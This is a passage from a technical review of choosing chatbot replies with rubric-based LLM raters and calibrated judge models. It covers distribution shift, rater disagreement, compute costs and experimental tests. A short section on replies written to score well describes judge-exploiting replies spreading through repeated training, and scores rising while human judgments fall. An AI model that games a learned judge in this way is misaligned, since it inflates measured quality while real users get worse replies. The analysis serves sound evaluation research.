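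The evidence is a little stronger than that p-value suggests, because the version that looked ahead scored higher in all seven rounds, by 0.21 points on average. But GPT-3.5 both played the patients and scored the conversations, and its scores correlated only moderately with human assessments. Both studies also used the look-ahead reward to train a model, so they don't show how well it works for choosing replies in a live conversation.

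Other recent methods differ mainly in how they count the future. *MICA* (2026), on emotional support, gives every turn its own reward and defines the long-run value of the reply at turn $t$ as

$$\sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at turn $i$, $T$ is the last turn, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes later turns count for less. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards a question for the information it yields immediately and adds a look-ahead value for the state of the conversation it leads to. *CollabSciReM* (2026) uses Wu and colleagues' reward for scientific conversations and looks at most four turns ahead, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially.

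Scores for whole conversations become an advantage when the system uses look-ahead. It could simulate several endings for each candidate, have the judge model predict scores for each completed conversation, and average the expected rewards. The model would then be evaluating whole conversations, as the judges did.

How good the chosen reply can be is limited by how closely the simulated user resembles the real one. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) reports satisfaction scores for five-turn conversations with two simulated users, a child and an expert. Except for the method it proposes, each way of choosing replies was best for only one of them. A system that simulated an expert while talking to a child could therefore choose a bad reply even if it simulated the later turns carefully.

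### New texts

Hashemi and colleagues tested one change of population, from simulated to real conversations. The correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction fell from 0.401 to 0.350, and the typical error rose from 0.396 to 0.422. The change was mild because the subject and the assistant's language model stayed the same and the judges came from the original pool. Hashemi and colleagues also describe the test conversations as only slightly different.

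Average satisfaction scores suggest that even moving from simulated to real conversations could affect selection. In the simulated conversations, the assistant without references averaged 2.3, while the four with references averaged between 2.9 and 3.1. In the real conversations, the assistant without references averaged 2.67, compared with 2.70 and 2.92 for the two with references. A network trained on the simulated conversations could learn that omitting references lowers the score by about 0.7 points, when the difference in real conversations was at most about 0.25. Selection based on its predictions would then choose replies with references too often.

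A change in the texts is easiest to handle if it only alters how common each kind of reply is. Singh and colleagues mention methods that give more weight to training examples resembling the new texts, but these methods need some examples of each kind. If a new language model writes replies unlike any in the training data, the predictions depend on the judge model's built-in assumptions. Singh and colleagues would want the judge model to spread its probability widely then, and they suggest averaging the predictions of several models.

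The relationship between the LLM rater's answers and human scores can also change in new texts. Hashemi and colleagues give the example of languages with little training data, where the LLM may rate less competently and replies may have faults that the rubric doesn't cover, such as the wrong level of formality. A reply in such a language could then receive the same LLM answers as an English one but a quite different human score.

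Features unrelated to quality can also differ between the training data and the candidates. *SDiaReward* (2026), which scores spoken dialogue, warns that a model moved from noisy online videos to studio recordings might reward the cleaner sound even when the conversation is worse. It counters this by keeping the average reward near zero within each type of recording. Such an error would affect the ranking only if the candidates differed in sound quality, for instance if they came from different speech systems.

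### New users and judges

When the judges change, the same reply can receive different scores, so reweighting old examples is not enough. Singh and colleagues tested the Marformer on judges it had not trained on, but only with synthetic data. They used the same judges throughout their test on real conversations.

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, measured how much scores depend on the rater. They collected 1,053 evaluations of 200 conversations about films, with about five people rating each conversation on 18 questions. Some raters were so much stricter than others that scores on 17 of the questions had zero reliability in a standard analysis that ignored these differences.

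Once the analysis adjusted for how strict each rater was, real differences between conversations became visible. They accounted for 30% of the variation in individual ratings of satisfaction and 12% of the variation in individual ratings of how human the recommender seemed. Averaging the ratings of about five people raised reliability from 0.30 to 0.69 for satisfaction and from 0.12 to 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed.

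Strictness alone doesn't change which candidate wins, but the remaining variation includes real disagreements about what makes a conversation good, and these can change the ranking.

Müller and colleagues used raters who only read the conversations, and they didn't compare the raters' scores with those of the people who had taken part. LLM-Rubric's judges read the simulated conversations but took part in the real ones, so the drop in correlation may partly reflect this change of role.

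### Replies written to score well

Hashemi and colleagues also warn that texts may change because people start using the predicted score as a target. Developers may tune a system to raise it, and in other uses, such as essay grading, writers have a reason to fool the scorer. Hashemi and colleagues did not test LLM-Rubric under these conditions, on new subjects, or as topics and users change over time.

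In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Goodman (2026) trained models to predict what a person would say next in a conversation, using an LLM rater's scores as the reward. The scores rose throughout training. But when human judges had to pick the more human-like of a real response and a generated one, they chose the model's response less often than before training. The effect was stronger when the model could reason before answering. Training directly on the real responses improved the results with human judges.

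With a fixed language model and few candidates, rare exploits stay rare among the selected replies. They can become common if a developer then trains the model on those replies. Suppose 1% of replies exploit a flaw in the judge model and always receive the highest predicted score. With four candidates, they make up 3.9% of the selected replies. If the language model learns to imitate the selected replies exactly and the process repeats, the share rises to 15% in the second round and 47% in the third, the same as in a single round with 64 candidates.

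### Checks on sent and rejected candidates

Each mismatch calls for a different comparison.

| Possible mismatch | Check |
|---|---|
| Scores missing for a reason | Assign judges at random to a random sample of texts, collect every score, and compare the scores with the predictions |
| Items that don't apply | Ask judges to choose between replies with and without references, and see whether the reward agrees |
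| Scores for whole conversations | Compare the predictions made when choosing a reply with judges' scores for the finished conversation |
| New language model | Have the same judges score old and new replies to the same messages |
| New judges | Have new judges score texts that the old judges have already scored |
| Replies written to score well | Look for predicted scores that rise over time while human scores don't |

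These checks can miss an error if the developer applies them only to replies that users have seen. Suppose the judge model predicts a score of 2.6 for clarifying questions that judges would score 3.3. The system instead sends direct answers, whose predicted and actual scores are both 3.0. An audit of the sent replies would show no prediction error, even though each reply scores 0.3 points lower than a clarifying question would have.

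Weighting can't fix this gap, because each weight is 1 divided by the candidate's chance of being scored, and that chance is zero for a rejected candidate. The developer has to give every candidate a known, nonzero chance of being scored. For a random sample of messages, a judge could score the sent candidate and one randomly drawn rejected candidate, without knowing which is which. With eight candidates per message, the scored rejected candidate represents all seven rejected ones, so it should count seven times as much as the sent one when the developer estimates the average error over all candidates.

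Using the same judge for both replies removes differences in strictness between judges. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, its average over 300 pairs has a standard error of 0.06 points. The developer can also group the pairs by kind of reply, such as a question paired with an answer, and compare the predicted and actual differences in each group. This would reveal the undervalued clarifying questions in the example if the sample includes enough of them.

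Scores given outside the conversation still don't measure how the conversation would have gone after a rejected reply. To measure that, the system would have to send a randomly chosen candidate in a small share of conversations, record that candidate's probability of being sent, and ask users to score the conversation at the end. Any safety filter should run before the random choice, so that the experiment never sends a reply the system would otherwise have blocked.

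## What selection experiments have found, and what selection costs

Hashemi and colleagues did not test LLM-Rubric on choosing among similar replies, so its accuracy on whole conversations is only indirect evidence for the selection rule. Other researchers have tested parts of the method. Some selected replies by rubric score but had a language model grade the result. Others had people grade the result, but used simpler predictions or changed several parts of the system at once.

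### Best-of-N with rubric scores

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A language model sampled 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers, an LLM rater scored them, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the highest-scoring answer. The selected answer beat a single sampled answer in all 32 settings. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40, on a 100-point scale.

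If answer quality is normally distributed and the rater's errors have the same spread for every answer, going from 4 to 40 candidates should multiply the gain by 2.1. The observed factor was 2.2, so these results show no sign of over-optimization. But the grader also used the rubric, so it could have missed faults the rubric doesn't cover.

The gains probably overstate what a dialogue system could achieve with general rubric items. A criterion written for one medical question may require the answer to mention, for example, that iron supplements can upset the stomach. A list of such criteria gives the rater much of the correct answer, whereas a general item on conciseness or overall satisfaction contains no facts about the question.

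Zhang and colleagues also asked whether more accurate judging is more useful, but they tested this in reinforcement learning rather than best-of-N. Their model learned from score differences among eight answers to the same question, and selection depends on the same differences. GPT-OSS-20B's 0–10 scores matched the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than its true-or-false verdicts did, yet training on the 0–10 scores gave better results in seven of eight comparisons.

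A likely reason is that the finer scores produced fewer ties. If one answer barely misses a criterion and another ignores it, both fail a true-or-false test. Breaking ties helps only if the rater can tell which answer is better. With a weaker rater, Qwen2.5-3B, the 0–10 scores also reduced ties but gave better results in only three of eight comparisons.

### Selection judged by people

In *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics*, Sato, Baba and colleagues (2025) built a chat system that selects replies by a predicted human score. The system talks about a topic such as fishing while trying to learn something unrelated, such as whether the user is particular about audio equipment. Human raters score each of its turns from 1 to 3, where 3 means most people wouldn't find the turn abrupt.

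At each turn, the system writes 16 candidates. Seven ask about the hidden subject by linking it to the topic in different ways, and seven lead up to such a question. One comes from a plain instruction, and one continues the chat. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human ratings predicts each candidate's score. If any of the seven questions are acceptable, the system sends the one with the highest probability of a 3. Otherwise, it moves to the next group. Within each group, this is selection by expected reward, with $f(3) = 1$ and $f(1) = f(2) = 0$.

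| System | Learned the information | No abrupt turns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with basic instructions | 74% | 38% | 16% |
| GPT-4o with detailed advice | 92% | 22% | 18% |
| Selection from 16 candidates | 50% | 82% | 40% |

Each system held 50 chats with people, so the difference in the last column is unlikely to be due to chance. But the third system also had better-designed candidates. Without a version that chose at random from the same 16, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from selection. Avoiding abrupt turns also meant that the system learned the information in only half of its chats.

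Dialogue systems used rankers before large language models became common. *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement* (Deriu and Cieliebak, 2019) used predicted human ratings to choose among replies from five chatbots. People rated the resulting dialogues 3.47 on average, against 3.31 for the best single chatbot, although each system was talking to itself. *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) describes an Alexa chatbot that ranked replies from several models and templates. *A systematic evaluation of response selection for open domain dialogue* (Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues, 2022) found that rankers chose better when trained on several human-labelled candidates for the same dialogue.

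### Telling apart replies to the same message

In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 ranked replies to the same prompt less well than its overall correlation with the reference scores suggested. These replies came from models that differed in size and instructions, whereas a dialogue system usually samples all its candidates from one model.

Landesberg also ran a pilot with this more common arrangement. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four replies to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini chose among them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts. GPT-4.1-mini picked the best reply 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice, and achieved 2.2% of the possible improvement. With only 24 prompts, these figures are very uncertain.

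Unrealistic candidates can hide a judge's difficulty in distinguishing realistic ones. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set in the main experiment, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible improvement rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though it was no better than before at distinguishing the original four responses.

### The mean and the most likely score

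Wang and colleagues compared choosing responses by the mean of a judge's score distribution with choosing them by its most likely score. In 92 of 120 comparisons covering different models, prompts and test sets, the mean was more accurate at identifying the response people preferred. When judges scored each response separately, without writing out their reasoning, using the mean instead of the most likely score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

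Almost all of this gain came from ties, which counted as half a correct answer. Llama's most likely scores were equal in 35% of pairs, and in those pairs the mean was right 69% of the time. This accounts for a gain of

$$0.35 \times (0.69 - 0.50) = 0.067,$$

out of a total of 0.071. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 0.037 out of 0.040. Using more score levels didn't solve the problem. On a scale from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, the most likely scores still tied in 24% of pairs for Llama and 20% for GPT-4o.

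The mean was also more useful when the rater gave a score without first writing out its reasoning. Removing the reasoning raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 points for the mean, but only 1.4 for the most likely score. After writing an argument, a rater tends to put nearly all its probability on the score the argument supports, which removes information about the other scores. These models were from 2024, and written reasoning may help newer raters with replies that need careful checking.

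*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared written verdicts on yes-or-no criteria with the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No". It also tested a probe, a small linear classifier applied to the rater's internal representation of the text and criterion. The table shows agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on science answers, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights met and unmet criteria equally.

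| Size of Qwen3 rater | Written verdict | Token probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The probe had an advantage because it was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. But when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7B model on such verdicts, its written answers reached only 0.708, well below the probe's result. These results suggest that a judge model could learn more from each call if it had access to the rater's internal states, whereas LLM-Rubric's network uses only the answer probabilities.

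The table doesn't show how well any of the methods would select replies. To compute agreement, Xie and colleagues turned each probability back into a yes or no, which discards the small differences that break ties. The target judgments also came from another language model, GPT-4o, although they matched a human check on about 91% of criteria, weighted by importance.

### Comparing candidates with one another

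In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu and colleagues tested whether LLM raters choose better when they can use the other candidates as references. Five Llama models each wrote 30 candidates per prompt. With Prometheus as the rater, reference-based MBR decoding raised the average win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, by 3.62 percentage points over the models' ordinary single outputs, compared with 1.74 for best-of-N. MBR decoding also beat best-of-N with other raters on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded the chosen replies from 1 to 10.

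| LLM rater | Gain from best-of-N | Gain from MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| JudgeLM 7B | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| JudgeLM 33B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. Raters may be poor at scoring a reply without a reference, and averaging over many references may smooth out their individual mistakes.

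A calibrated judge model could give some of the benefit of averaging without references. In best-of-N, Prometheus gave each candidate one whole number from 1 to 5, so with 30 candidates, at least six shared a score. MBR decoding averaged about 30 such numbers per candidate, which breaks most ties but takes about 30 times as many judge calls. An expected reward based on several score distributions also breaks ties, and some of the rater's mistakes on separate items may cancel out. The experiment therefore doesn't show that MBR decoding would beat a calibrated judge model.

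However, calibration can't supply facts that the rater lacks. If 25 of 30 replies give the same range of IP addresses, their agreement is evidence that the range is correct. A judge model that evaluates one candidate at a time never receives this evidence. A developer could add each candidate's average reference-based score as another input to the judge model, which would learn from human scores how much weight to give it. This would help most on factual questions and least where good replies differ.

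Comparing responses directly worked better than scoring them separately when choosing between two responses, but worse when choosing among four. On 7,000 pairs in Landesberg's study, GPT-5 achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement with direct comparison and 21.1% with separate scores. Direct comparison also reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. With four responses, switching from separate scores to comparing all six pairs lowered the share of possible improvement from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as separate scoring.

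### What a selected reply costs

Rating $N$ candidates on $I$ rubric items, with a separate call for each item, takes $N \times I$ rater calls. With eight candidates and nine items, one reply takes 72 calls, plus the generation of seven extra candidates. If the candidates have no references, LLM-Rubric skips four items, which reduces the total to 40 calls. MBR decoding compares each candidate with the $N - 1$ others.

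| Method | Calls for 8 candidates | Calls for 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One question per candidate | 8 | 30 |
| Nine rubric items per candidate | 72 | 270 |
| Every other candidate as a reference | 56 | 870 |

With nine items, MBR decoding needs fewer calls below 10 candidates and more above it.

The number of calls can exaggerate the cost, because much of the input is repeated. Suppose the dialogue has 1,000 tokens, each candidate 200 and each rubric item 100. Processing everything from scratch in 72 calls means reading 93,600 tokens. If the item comes last in the prompt, the system can process the dialogue once, process each candidate once, and reuse the results. It then reads only

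$$1{,}000 + 8 \times 200 + 72 \times 100 = 9{,}800$$

tokens. The calls can also run in parallel, so 72 calls needn't take much longer than one. But the user still has to wait until the system has written and scored whole candidates, whereas an ordinary chatbot can show its first words immediately.

Putting all nine items in one prompt reduces the 72 calls to eight. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this lowered the rater's accuracy in seven of eight settings and usually produced more ties. The weaker rater became more lenient, especially on items early and in the middle of the list. When the system reuses earlier processing, the input in the example is 9,800 tokens whether or not the items are combined.

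A smaller rater needs less compute per call. When Xie and colleagues used rubric scores as a training reward, a probe on a 1.7B model produced a better policy than the written verdicts of an 8B model. The policies' rubric scores were 0.643 and 0.594, respectively, and the larger rater took 10.7 times as long. Adding raters increases the compute needed. Across 16 settings, Liu and colleagues combined six small raters and improved the rank correlation with reference scores by an average of 0.039 over the best single rater in each setting.

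Extra computation may also be better used to improve a reply than to choose one. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM rater write feedback on a single answer, then had the original model use that feedback to revise the answer. One revision raised the average grade in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

A developer can avoid the extra computation per reply by training the language model to prefer the candidates that selection would choose. Three rounds of such training on MBR choices raised the single-output AlpacaEval win rate of Wu and colleagues' 13B model from 8.2% to 15.3%, compared with 13.6% for the original model with MBR decoding. For the 7B model, training recovered most but not all of the gain from MBR decoding. Training on selected replies can also make the model more likely to exploit flaws in the rater's scoring, and the reward is harder to change afterwards.

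### Asking only questions that could change the choice

Many of the 72 answers won't affect which reply the system sends. If one candidate is clearly ahead after a few questions, further questions about the weakest candidates are wasted. The value of information, or VOI, measures how much a question is expected to improve the choice. Singh and colleagues describe it as a use for the Marformer's predictions. For reply selection, their formula becomes

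$$\text{VOI}(q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\Big[\max_k \hat r_k(a) - \hat r_w(a)\Big].$$

Here $q$ is a question about one candidate, $P(a)$ is the predicted probability of answer $a$, $w$ is the current leading candidate, and $\hat r_k(a)$ is the expected reward of candidate $k$ after answer $a$. The bracketed term is the improvement from switching to the new leader, so it is zero for any answer that leaves the choice unchanged.

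Suppose the leading candidate has an expected reward of 3.2 and the runner-up 3.0. A question about the runner-up's accuracy has two equally likely answers, which would change its expected reward to 3.5 or 2.5. The VOI is

$$0.5 \times (3.5 - 3.2) + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15.$$

A question that could only move the runner-up to 3.1 or 2.9 has a VOI of zero, however uncertain its answer is.

The system should ask a question only if its VOI is greater than its cost, measured in the same units as the reward. If a designer would give up 0.01 reward points to save one call, the accuracy question is worth asking. Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the question with the highest return, (VOI − cost) / cost. The system repeats this process after each answer until no question has a VOI greater than its cost.

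Considering only the next question can stop this process too early. Suppose two independent questions could each raise or lower the runner-up's score of 3.0 by 0.15. Neither can change the choice alone, because 3.15 is still below the leader's 3.2. Together they have a one-in-four chance of raising the runner-up to 3.3, so asking both improves the expected score of the chosen response by $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$.

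The Marformer is better suited to this procedure than LLM-Rubric's network because it can make predictions when some of the rater's answers are missing. With eight candidates and nine four-point items, the first step would require 288 predictions, one for each of the four possible answers to 72 questions. The model is small, so these predictions should take much less compute than the LLM calls they save. The calculation is approximate because the rater returns probabilities for all four answers rather than a single answer.

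Landesberg's results suggest that adaptive questioning can reduce the number of judge calls with little loss of accuracy. Scoring each of four responses once gave 48.4% accuracy. Scoring each one five times raised accuracy to 51.4% but took 20 calls per prompt. In a simulation on the same data, a rule that scored every response once, then rescored only the top two if their scores were close, reached 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls.

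A narrow lead is not enough to show that more information is valuable, because the two closest candidates may be equally good, and then it doesn't matter which is picked. In another test, Landesberg sent a quarter of the prompts to a stronger grader. Choosing the prompts with the closest scores gave only 5% of the improvement that perfect targeting would have given over random targeting. Choosing those where the rater reported the widest confidence intervals gave 26%. Value of information (VOI) accounts for both the chance of changing the choice and how much the change would help.

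A simpler way to save calls is to eliminate candidates in stages. The system could ask three questions about all eight candidates, three more about the best four, and the last three about the best two. This takes $24 + 12 + 6 = 42$ calls instead of 72. The order of the questions matters, because a candidate whose main strength is covered by a later question may be eliminated in the first stage.

### A direct test of the method

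An experiment could test the full selection rule by having people score the replies it chooses. The researchers would train a judge model on human scores for individual replies, including several candidates for the same message. They would then sample eight candidates from one language model for each of a set of new messages. Before selecting any replies, they would fix the rubric, the reward function and the panel of judges.

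Several methods would choose from the same eight candidates:

- a random choice, to measure whether selection helps at all
- the longest reply, to check whether the judge model has learned more than a preference for length
- the LLM rater's mean score on a single question about overall satisfaction
- the sum of its uncalibrated mean scores on all nine items
- the calibrated judge model with the same additive reward
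- MBR decoding with a similar number of rater calls.

Comparing the fourth and fifth methods would isolate the effect of calibration. The third method uses far fewer calls per candidate than the fifth, so the researchers should also test it with the same total number of calls. For instance, 72 calls could score 72 candidates on one question instead of eight candidates on nine.

Judges would score the chosen replies in random order without knowing which method had chosen them. When two methods choose the same reply, their difference is zero and that comparison needs no scores. Suppose two methods disagree on half of the messages, and the difference between their replies' rewards on those messages has a standard deviation of 1 point. Detecting an average advantage of 0.1 points over all messages with 80% probability would take about 400 messages, of which about 200 would need scores.

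Judges should score all eight candidates for a smaller set of messages. This would give the correlation within messages and the share of the possible improvement that each method achieves. Because human scores are noisy too, a second set of scores from other judges on the same panel should determine the value of the best candidate.

The experiment could also test personalization. The judge model would choose one reply for judge 1 and another for judge 2, and both judges would score both replies. If the personal predictions help, each judge should score the reply chosen for them higher than the other reply.
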